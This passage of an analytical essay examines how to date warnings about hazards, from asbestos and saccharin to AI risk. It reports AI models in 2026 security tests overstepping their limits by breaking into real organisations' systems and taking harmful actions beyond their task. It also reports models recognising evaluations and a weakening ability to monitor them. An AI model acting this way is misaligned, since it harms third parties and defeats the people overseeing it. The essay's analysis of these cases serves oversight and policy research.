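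As with the warnings before the loss of *Challenger*, the cost of acting also has to include precautions taken in response to false warnings. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are true, each precaution costs 1 million euros, and each true hazard would do 4 million euros of damage. Acting on all 100 warnings would cost 100 million euros and prevent 80 million euros of damage. Counting only the 20 true cases puts the cost at 20 million euros, which makes acting look clearly worthwhile.

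If each true hazard would have done 10 million euros of damage instead, acting on every warning would have prevented 200 million euros of damage at a cost of 100 million. Selection therefore means that nobody can judge a policy of early action from the true warnings alone, not that early action was a mistake.

The choice of cases can also lengthen the average lag, because hazards tend to become famous when institutions respond slowly. The European Environment Agency lists thalidomide among the subjects it did not cover. The drug's German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, less than two weeks after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company that it was causing birth defects. Including a few cases like this would shorten the average, although thalidomide had already harmed thousands of children and there had been earlier reports that it damaged nerves.

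*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources review of a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, describes a better sample. Mazur took 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971 from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had not limited his list to warnings that proved true. With decades of further evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

That makes 58% of the warnings true, although with only 31 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 74%. If a typical warning has a 58% chance of being true, it easily passes a 10% threshold for action, so Mazur's count gives some support to acting early. But the sample includes only warnings that caused a public controversy, and Deane's few lines in an annual report would not have qualified.

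Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the true warnings at the time. According to Resources, a warning was more likely to be true if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from a government official or a campaign group, or if it appeared when few other health scares were in the news. The amount of press coverage made no difference. Mazur found these patterns after deciding which warnings were valid, and a search through 31 cases can turn up patterns by chance. Testing them on warnings issued since 1971 would show much more convincingly whether they are useful.

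### The search for false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors looked for false alarms by asking people from industry for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary. Some pointed to *Facts Versus Fears*, an American publication with about 25 examples. The European Environment Agency offered to print the strongest half dozen, but the people who had recommended the publication declined after looking at the cases more closely. Other suggestions included the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

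Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) later made a more systematic search. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, they collected 88 alleged false alarms from published work and interviews, and accepted only four. Hansen and Tickner updated the analysis in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume of *Late Lessons*. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", a probability of 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and on journal articles if there were neither.

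Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Later evidence supports the warning | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators took no action | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic considered only one of several possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
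| Risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Both conditions are met | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 American mass vaccination against swine flu, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false positives, four (12.5%) were false positives. Another 32 cases are undecided and cannot be counted as either. If half of them later proved harmless, the false-positive rate would be 20 out of 64, or 31%. Four out of all 88 cases is less than 5%, but that is not the false-alarm rate for precautionary regulation, because the total includes the undecided cases.

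A study of regulation can reasonably leave out unregulated alarms, but an estimate of how often credible warnings prove true should include the warning about the measles vaccine, which regulators rightly did not restrict. The 11 unregulated cases cannot all count as false alarms, though, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women.

Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the idea of the study, but in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) he argued that the researchers' criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. According to Cox, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and accepted ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. They also counted a company's contamination of its own product as a real risk. If he is right, they may have found few false alarms because their method rarely allowed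 them to find any.

This criticism has some merit. The list includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the real risks, although food agencies generally consider normal amounts safe. But other classifications understate the risk. The list treats mad cow disease and its human form as undecided, although the human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that few were false positives.

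Their standard also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because proving that something is harmless usually takes much more evidence than raising a suspicion. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, the real hazards that regulators missed. But they do not apply an equally strict test to a comparable list of alleged false negatives. The 88 cases also came largely from critics of regulation, so they are no more representative of all warnings than the European Environment Agency's 14 case studies.

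### Swine flu and saccharin

False alarms show that a short lag can lead to a mistake. In late January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. On 24 March, about two months later, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population.

The epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million vaccinations.

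Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight. Several theories of the time suggested that a new epidemic was due, and no new strain had appeared without causing one. But officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread, as one member of the government's advisory committee suggested. Storing it would have required less evidence than injecting 200 million people. The head of the federal disease control agency rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine after the virus began to spread might take too long.

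Saccharin is a better test of how evidence looks before the outcome is known. American regulators decided in 1977 to require a warning label on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Reason quotes a 1979 Washington Post article that reported a "broad scientific consensus" that saccharin causes cancer. The US government added it to its list of suspected human carcinogens in 1981. Scientists later concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats does not apply to people, and the government removed it from the list in 2000.

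If saccharin had proved dangerous to people, a historian could easily have cited the rat studies as the first credible warning and the reported consensus as proof that the case was settled by 1979. A newspaper's phrase is weak evidence of what scientists believed, and Bailey was searching for past uses of "scientific consensus" to show that such claims can be wrong. But the official listing shows that concern went well beyond the press.

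Hansen and Tickner say the label was not unjustified when regulators required it, because nobody could have known that the rat results would not apply to people. This is a fair way to judge a false alarm, and officials who missed a real hazard deserve the same allowance for what they could not have known. The chapter also suggests that regulators can correct excessive caution quickly, but saccharin stayed on the list for 19 years. Measuring a delay in lifting an unnecessary precaution raises the same problem as measuring any other delay, because someone has to decide when the evidence of safety became strong enough.

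### Seventeen years from research to practice

Medical researchers have had the same difficulty measuring how long useful discoveries take to reach patients. Many articles put the delay at 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* and found that few had measured the same interval.

Three of the sources that Morris and colleagues discuss gave a figure of 17 years, but for different delays. Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up the results of separate studies. Grant and colleagues traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of scientific papers, which spanned between 13 and 21 years. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the figures may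 agree partly because citation records and people's memories make longer delays hard to measure.

The first of these estimates is also less exact than it looks, because one of the studies whose delays Balas and Boren added up gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues allowed for this range and got a total of 17 to 23 years.

Balas and Boren made a separate estimate, which later writers seldom mention. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, explain that the share of patients receiving a recommended treatment rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year across nine areas of medicine. At that rate, a treatment took 15.6 years to reach half of patients. This figure depends heavily on the choice of one half as the end point, because if use grew steadily, a treatment would reach a quarter of patients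 in about eight years and 80% in 25.

Many articles still repeat the single figure of 17 years despite these objections. Thomson and colleagues examined 135 recent articles that cited Balas and Boren, and 77 repeated it. Newer results also vary. *So what?* describes research by Khan and colleagues on five cancer control practices, which took 13 to 21 years to go from publication to use, with an average of 15.

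The assumed lag can change decisions about money. One study of British heart disease research assumed a lag of 17 years and estimated that the health benefits alone gave a return of 9% a year. According to Morris and colleagues, assuming a lag of 10 years raised the estimated return to 13%, and 25 years lowered it to 6%.

According to the same review, passive smoking studies that found harm took about three years from the start of funding to publication, while those that found none took five to seven. If this pattern is common, studies that find no harm from a suspected hazard will tend to appear a few years after those that find harm. An analyst who uses only published studies to date when the evidence became decisive will then get an earlier date than one who could see all the completed work.

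A long delay is not always a failure. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of surgical trials in England, found that decision-makers considered the new results but often had plausible reasons not to change practice on the basis of one trial. Doctors can also adopt a treatment too soon. Morris and colleagues report that many gave heart attack patients lidocaine preventively for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

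Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) set out a more careful method in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, a plan for a study of 159 articles on drugs for anaemia in kidney disease. They will measure the delay from when a trial's results first become public, whether in a journal, an early draft or an online registry, to when a systematically prepared guideline first uses those results in a recommendation. Two people will record the start date independently and discuss any differences.

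All 159 articles had already contributed to a guideline, so the sample leaves out trials that never did, a weakness that Alper and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose ten trials appear in the same year. Six reach guidelines after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and four have still not done so after 20. The six that reached guidelines took seven years on average, but the median wait for all ten is 11 years. Alper and colleagues intend to use survival analysis, which can include unfinished waits like these if the sample contains them. A study of hazards has the same problem if it samples only hazards that governments eventually regulated, because it leaves out the ones they still ignore.

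### How to report a lag

A useful report begins by naming the harm and the action. It then states the action threshold and gives all the start dates that a reasonable person might defend under it. For asbestos in Britain, the result might look like this:

| Action | Harm | Evidence required | Possible start dates | Date of action | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of workers' health | Asbestosis | Reasonable suspicion | 1898 to 1910 | 1928 | 18 to 30 years |
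| Binding rules on factory dust | Asbestosis | Harm more likely than not | 1924 to 1930 | 1931 | 1 to 7 years |
| Ban on blue asbestos | Mesothelioma | Strong evidence | 1960 to 1965 | 1985 | 20 to 25 years |

The lag is shortest for the 1931 rules, which historians have argued about most. For the survey, where the case against the Factory Inspectorate is strongest, the lag is at least 18 years, or 7 to 19 years if the 1917 inquiry counts as a survey. The table shows where the two sides disagree.

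Terms such as "reasonable suspicion" are vague, so where possible the analyst should give the threshold as a probability and show the costs and losses used to calculate it. The threshold can change without new evidence. As manufacturers developed substitutes for asbestos, a ban became cheaper, so a lower probability of harm was enough to justify one.

It also helps to set the rules for choosing dates before calculating any lags, as Alper and colleagues have done for clinical trials. Otherwise an analyst who already believes officials were negligent can keep searching for an earlier warning, and one who wants to defend them can keep asking for stronger proof. Applying the same rules to saccharin and swine flu would show how often they select a warning that later proved false.

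## Whether the evidence on AI risk is already decisive

People who argue about whether the evidence on AI risk is decisive may be arguing about any of three claims, and the evidence for one does not settle the others.

| Claim | Main evidence so far | Measures it could justify | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models sometimes act against their developers' intentions | Incidents that developers and testers reported in 2026 | Secure test environments, monitoring, incident reports | Low, because these measures are cheap |
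| Future models could escape human control | Trends in what models can do and how well people can oversee them | Independent assessments, legal duties to disclose risks | Low to moderate |
| Catastrophe is likely enough to justify a given costly measure | Forecasts and arguments | A long halt in training more capable models | Depends on the cost, the loss and how well the measure works |

### Models that acted against their developers' intentions

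*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. In every case the instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

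The company interpreted the same transcripts differently in July and September. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as simulated. It then reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

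Anthropic wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude said. A future historian could reasonably date the first credible warning to July or September. But anyone who reads the September assessment first will find it hard to see how the July account seemed reasonable.

The claim that models sometimes act against their developers' intentions now meets almost any standard of proof. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the incidents down, yet it published the worst transcript for others to check. Other organisations have reported similar events. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes an incident at AISI in which agents took sustained action against real people beyond their task. AISI paused its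 highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls and resumed most testing by October. A pause of a few weeks does little harm, so even a modest probability of another incident would have justified it.

The frequency of such behaviour is much less certain. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for one, so dividing the seven runs involved by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company warns that these rates may not apply in real settings.

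The incidents are weaker evidence that future models could escape human control. The models pursued the tasks they had, worked alone and did not hide what they did. One stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, though it usually carried on when researchers reran it. Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if future models will escape control and a 60% chance if they will not, since careless pursuit of a task could produce them in either case. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability of escape to only about 14%.

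### Whether future models could escape control

The evidence on control comes mostly from trends. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace reading it.

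AISI published its expectation before the results, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. But "faster than anticipated" is not quantified, so the size of the surprise is unknown. The findings also concern whether people would notice a model misbehaving, and a model that is hard to monitor may still behave well.

Weaker oversight makes reassuring test results less informative. Suppose a test flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Dangerous models then pass 40% of the time and safe ones 80%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 10% probability of danger to about 5%. If dangerous models behave better when they suspect a test, and it flags only 25% of them, they pass 75% of the time. The ratio then rises to 0.94, and a pass lowers the probability only to 9.4%.

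AISI found that a pre-release version of one Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misbehaviour in the 2026 incidents could be. A clean test record is therefore poor evidence of safety, though that weakness is not evidence of danger.

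A model would also need considerable skill to escape control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures skill by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

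The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, an error as large as the normal difference between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the newest figure, 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in ability.

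Models did worse on METR's tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a long escape from people trying to prevent it would probably require judgment as well as programming skill.

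Some of the most relevant evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence is what Baron and Hershey call Actor Information. It is relevant to judging Anthropic's decisions, but not those of a legislator who could read only the redacted version.

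The published evidence is enough to show that loss of control is a realistic possibility. It falls well short of showing that loss of control is more likely than not, because it consists of rising skill, weakening oversight and cases of recklessness, and includes no case in which a model set out to escape control and succeeded.

### How likely a catastrophe would have to be

Surveys of experts give the most direct estimates of catastrophic risk, but the best-known ones predate the evidence of 2025 and 2026. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

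The wording affected the medians too. Respondents asked only about catastrophes caused by an inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about any catastrophe caused by AI gave 5%. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one, so these answers are rough impressions. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

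*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 tournament that compared specialists with people who have a good record as forecasters. AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while the forecasters gave 0.38%. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and the forecasters 2.3%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year. This is a reason to trust the forecasters' low estimate of extinction somewhat less, though a mistake about mathematics does not show that their extinction estimate was wrong.

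Whether any of these probabilities is high enough to justify action depends on the measure proposed. Suppose a restriction would do a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe. If it would prevent the catastrophe, it is justified when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%. If it would reduce that chance by only a tenth, the threshold rises to 1%, which the specialists' 3% exceeds but the forecasters' 0.38% does not. If it would halve the chance, the threshold is 0.2%, and both estimates exceed it. A large disagreement about probability may therefore matter less than a disagreement about how well the measure works.

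Agreement that the risk deserves attention does not show that the evidence is decisive. In Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both agree with that and still support very different laws.

### The case for strong measures now

Mowshowitz (2026) argues for urgency in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems with less and less human help. By his summary of METR's assessment, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to three times, and AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating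 further. Mowshowitz writes that, by simple extrapolation, full self-improvement may be less than a year away, and he expects it to go badly if it comes that quickly.

The argument for temporarily halting AI development does not require certainty about the risk. If oversight is weakening while AI capability grows, people may have less chance to correct a mistake next year than they have now. An unnecessary halt would delay benefits, including new medicines, but developers could resume afterwards, whereas nobody could undo a permanent loss of control. This difference matters more than any single incident because it reduces the evidence needed to justify a temporary halt, even for people who think catastrophe unlikely.

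Anthropic's assessment gives this side some support. The company says it is critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance, and it favours coordinated, verifiable pacing of the most advanced development. Companies seldom ask for limits on their own business, though a coordinated slowdown could also protect a leading company from its rivals.

The argument is weakest where it moves from faster research to catastrophe. METR's estimate covers the speed of research at one company and has a wide range. Even if it is right, predicting how badly self-improvement would go requires assumptions about what very capable systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

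### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, give the best-known sceptical argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories and institutions had to reorganise around it. They expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to keep control of it with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They prefer measures that help society withstand failures, and argue that restricting powerful AI to a few developers could make society more fragile. If they are right that it would, the restriction would not be justified however likely a catastrophe was, because it would not reduce the risk.

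The incidents of 2026 support both sides of this argument. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet, as it had intended. If so, ordinary security would have been enough. But a leading developer and its testing partner failed to apply it, which is some reason to doubt that others will do so reliably.

Sceptics about timing argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a benchmark, but gaps this large undermine forecasts that treat benchmark performance as equivalent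 to performance in real work.

A forecaster can doubt that AI will advance rapidly in the next few years and still give that outcome a substantial probability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but put the chance of a rapid escalation to AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Such an escalation need not end in catastrophe, but a 20% chance of it within a few years would justify a good deal of preparation.

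Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the probabilities themselves, writing in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) They are right that 5% should not be treated as if it were a measured accident rate. But a government that rejects a measure because the danger is too remote has judged that the probability is below some threshold, whether or not it writes the number down.

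### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies the same idea to state policy and adds that researchers still have a limited set of techniques for finding out what models can do.

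Fast progress makes waiting for more evidence riskier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a study that takes a year to run and publish will describe models far less capable than those in use when it appears. Asbestos factory owners could point to cleaner workplaces, and AI developers can similarly reply that newer models behave better, as Anthropic's did in the simulated incident. Critics can reply that newer models are also more capable, and neither side can settle the disagreement with data on old models.

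Bommasani and colleagues, mostly academic researchers, argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. Their 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, also argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Requiring strong evidence first guards against laws that are hard to reverse and may not work. But it bases the standard of evidence only on the policy's downsides, while the evidence needed to justify acting also depends on how much harm the hazard could do.

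Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from collecting the evidence they are waiting for. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to adopt, without delay, rules that make developers register large models, report incidents, pay for independent assessments and protect whistleblowers. They list 15 goals for such rules.

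This is the most useful answer to the dilemma because it separates undemanding measures that produce information from demanding ones that depend on it. Casper and colleagues somewhat understate the drawbacks when they call the downside of registration practically negligible. Registration may be easy, but independent assessments require skilled staff and access to secrets, and METR's redacted report shows that an assessment can still leave the public without the key evidence. These drawbacks are still small compared with those of a long halt in development.

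The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want more testing, disclosure and monitoring. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belonged to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

### Past hazards as an analogy

Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change to show where demands for more evidence can lead. In each case, industries used scientific uncertainty to delay action. The paper also quotes three calls for more evidence without attribution and invites readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate action in 1990, and American legislators writing about an AI bill in 2024.

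All four historical hazards on the list proved real, so the list has the same flaw as histories that include only true warnings. Someone who asked for stronger evidence against saccharin in 1979 would have sounded much like the doctor of 1965, but would have been right. If people demand stronger evidence about as often when a suspected hazard is false as when it is real, the demand is almost no evidence either way. The comparison does show that an industry's call for more research is no reason to believe its product is safe.

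The paper's evidence on conflicts of interest has a similar limit. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, among them a vice president at Meta and the founders of several AI companies. They are right that readers should have known about these ties. The omission is a reason to check the article's argument more carefully, as Bartrip's support from Turner & Newall was for his, but the argument could still be correct.

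The example of the space shuttle *Challenger* is stronger because it depends on arithmetic rather than on knowing the outcome. *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it was lost. If each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 63% of the time. The safe flights were therefore only weak evidence against a risk that large, with a likelihood ratio of 0.63 relative to no risk. A few years of widespread AI use without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence against a rare one, and weaker still if the danger comes only from models more capable than today's.

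Evidence-seeking rules that impose little burden can be worth having even if most warnings are false, because they help show which warnings are false. The case for these rules therefore does not depend on the list of past hazards. A fair comparison with past hazards would also have to include false alarms, such as the swine flu warning that led to the 1976 vaccination campaign.

### Borrowing a verdict from the future

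An imagined future consensus is not evidence about AI risk, though people who want action sometimes appeal to one when they argue that future historians will be amazed at how long governments waited. If a catastrophe happens, nearly everyone will agree that the danger was real, and hindsight bias will make the incidents of 2026 look like obvious warnings. But that agreement exists only in the futures where the catastrophe happens, so someone who puts its probability at 5% has no reason to raise that estimate after imagining how convinced the survivors would be.

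The phrase "early warning" makes the same mistake easier to make. "The incidents of 2026 were an early warning" is what Danto called a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by reference to later events. Nobody can yet know whether something worse will follow those incidents or developers will soon fix the problem.

Hindsight bias requires a known outcome, and AI risk has none. It is therefore also a mistake to say that concern about AI is only hindsight, or that critics will be able to blame today's decision-makers only with hindsight. If an official reads AISI's report today and does nothing, a fair critic can later judge that decision by the report, which will still be on record. Under the English courts' reasoning in *Baker*, a developer that has studied its own incidents closely should expect an earlier date of knowledge than a company that only uses its models.

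The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a valid way to learn from one's own future opinions in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that people often expect to become more worried as AI grows more capable, yet wait until they see it happen. A consistent person should not be able to predict the direction in which they will change their mind on average, because the expected change should already be part of their present view. In symbols, if the possible findings are 1, 2 and so on,

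present probability = Σ (chance of finding *i*) × (probability after finding *i*)

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. They also think there is a 40% chance that AI will be doing most AI research within two years, and they would raise their estimate to 30% if they saw that happen. Even if their estimate fell to zero otherwise, the average of their possible future estimates would be 0.40 × 30%, or 12%. They should therefore raise the 5%, lower the 30%, or lower the 40%. By the same reasoning, someone at 5% can think there is at most a 10% chance that new evidence will ever raise their estimate to 50%.

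The rule also applies to people who are already worried. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, and would lower that to 10% after five quiet years, can give those quiet years a probability of at most 56%. If they think quiet years are more likely than that, their present estimate is too high.

Carlsmith's rule differs from borrowing a verdict because it weighs every possible future, including the reassuring ones, by its present probability. It also applies only to changes of mind that a person would regard as reasonable. Someone may expect to panic after a frightening news story, or to go along with alarmed colleagues, but neither is a reason for more concern now. Carlsmith describes feeling the risk more vividly after seeing progress that he had largely expected. People can learn from such a feeling that they had never fully accepted their own forecast, but it can also be an overreaction to a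 striking demonstration.

### What people can record now

To be useful to later historians, a record made today has to contain more than a general expression of concern. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2030, an AI system operates for at least a week against the wishes of the organisation responsible for it, despite attempts to stop it |
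| Present probability | 5% |
| Measure under consideration | Compulsory independent assessment before release |
| Action threshold | 1%, with the estimated cost, loss and effectiveness |
| Finding that would raise the probability | By the end of 2028, investigators confirm that a model in ordinary use concealed a serious action from its operators |
| Probability after that finding | 17% |
| Probability if no such finding appears | 2% |
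| Evidence available to the forecaster | Public documents only |

The figures must be consistent. For the weighted average of 17% and 2% to be 5%, the forecaster has to give the finding a 20% chance. If they privately think it much more likely, the entry shows the inconsistency that Carlsmith describes. The last item lets a later reader distinguish what the public could know from what a company or its assessors knew.

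The forecaster should give separate probabilities with and without the measure. Otherwise, if the measure succeeds, readers in 2031 may conclude that the concern was a false alarm. Stating in advance what would count as a false alarm also helps.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows why the original numbers are worth keeping. In January 2026 she forecast METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she judged her forecasts much too conservative. In November, METR reported up to 27 hours, close to her original median. The newer tasks were harder, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but her January forecast looks better now than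 it did to her in March. Without the written figures, she and her readers might have remembered only that she had underestimated AI.

One person's forecasts cannot show what specialists as a whole believe. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference work to form scientific consensus. A conference could also ask the same researchers the same questions every year, asking separately about misbehaviour, loss of control and catastrophe, and publish the full range of replies. The organisers would need to include people who think the risk is small and keep the wording fixed, since the surveys of AI researchers show that a change in wording can double the median answer.
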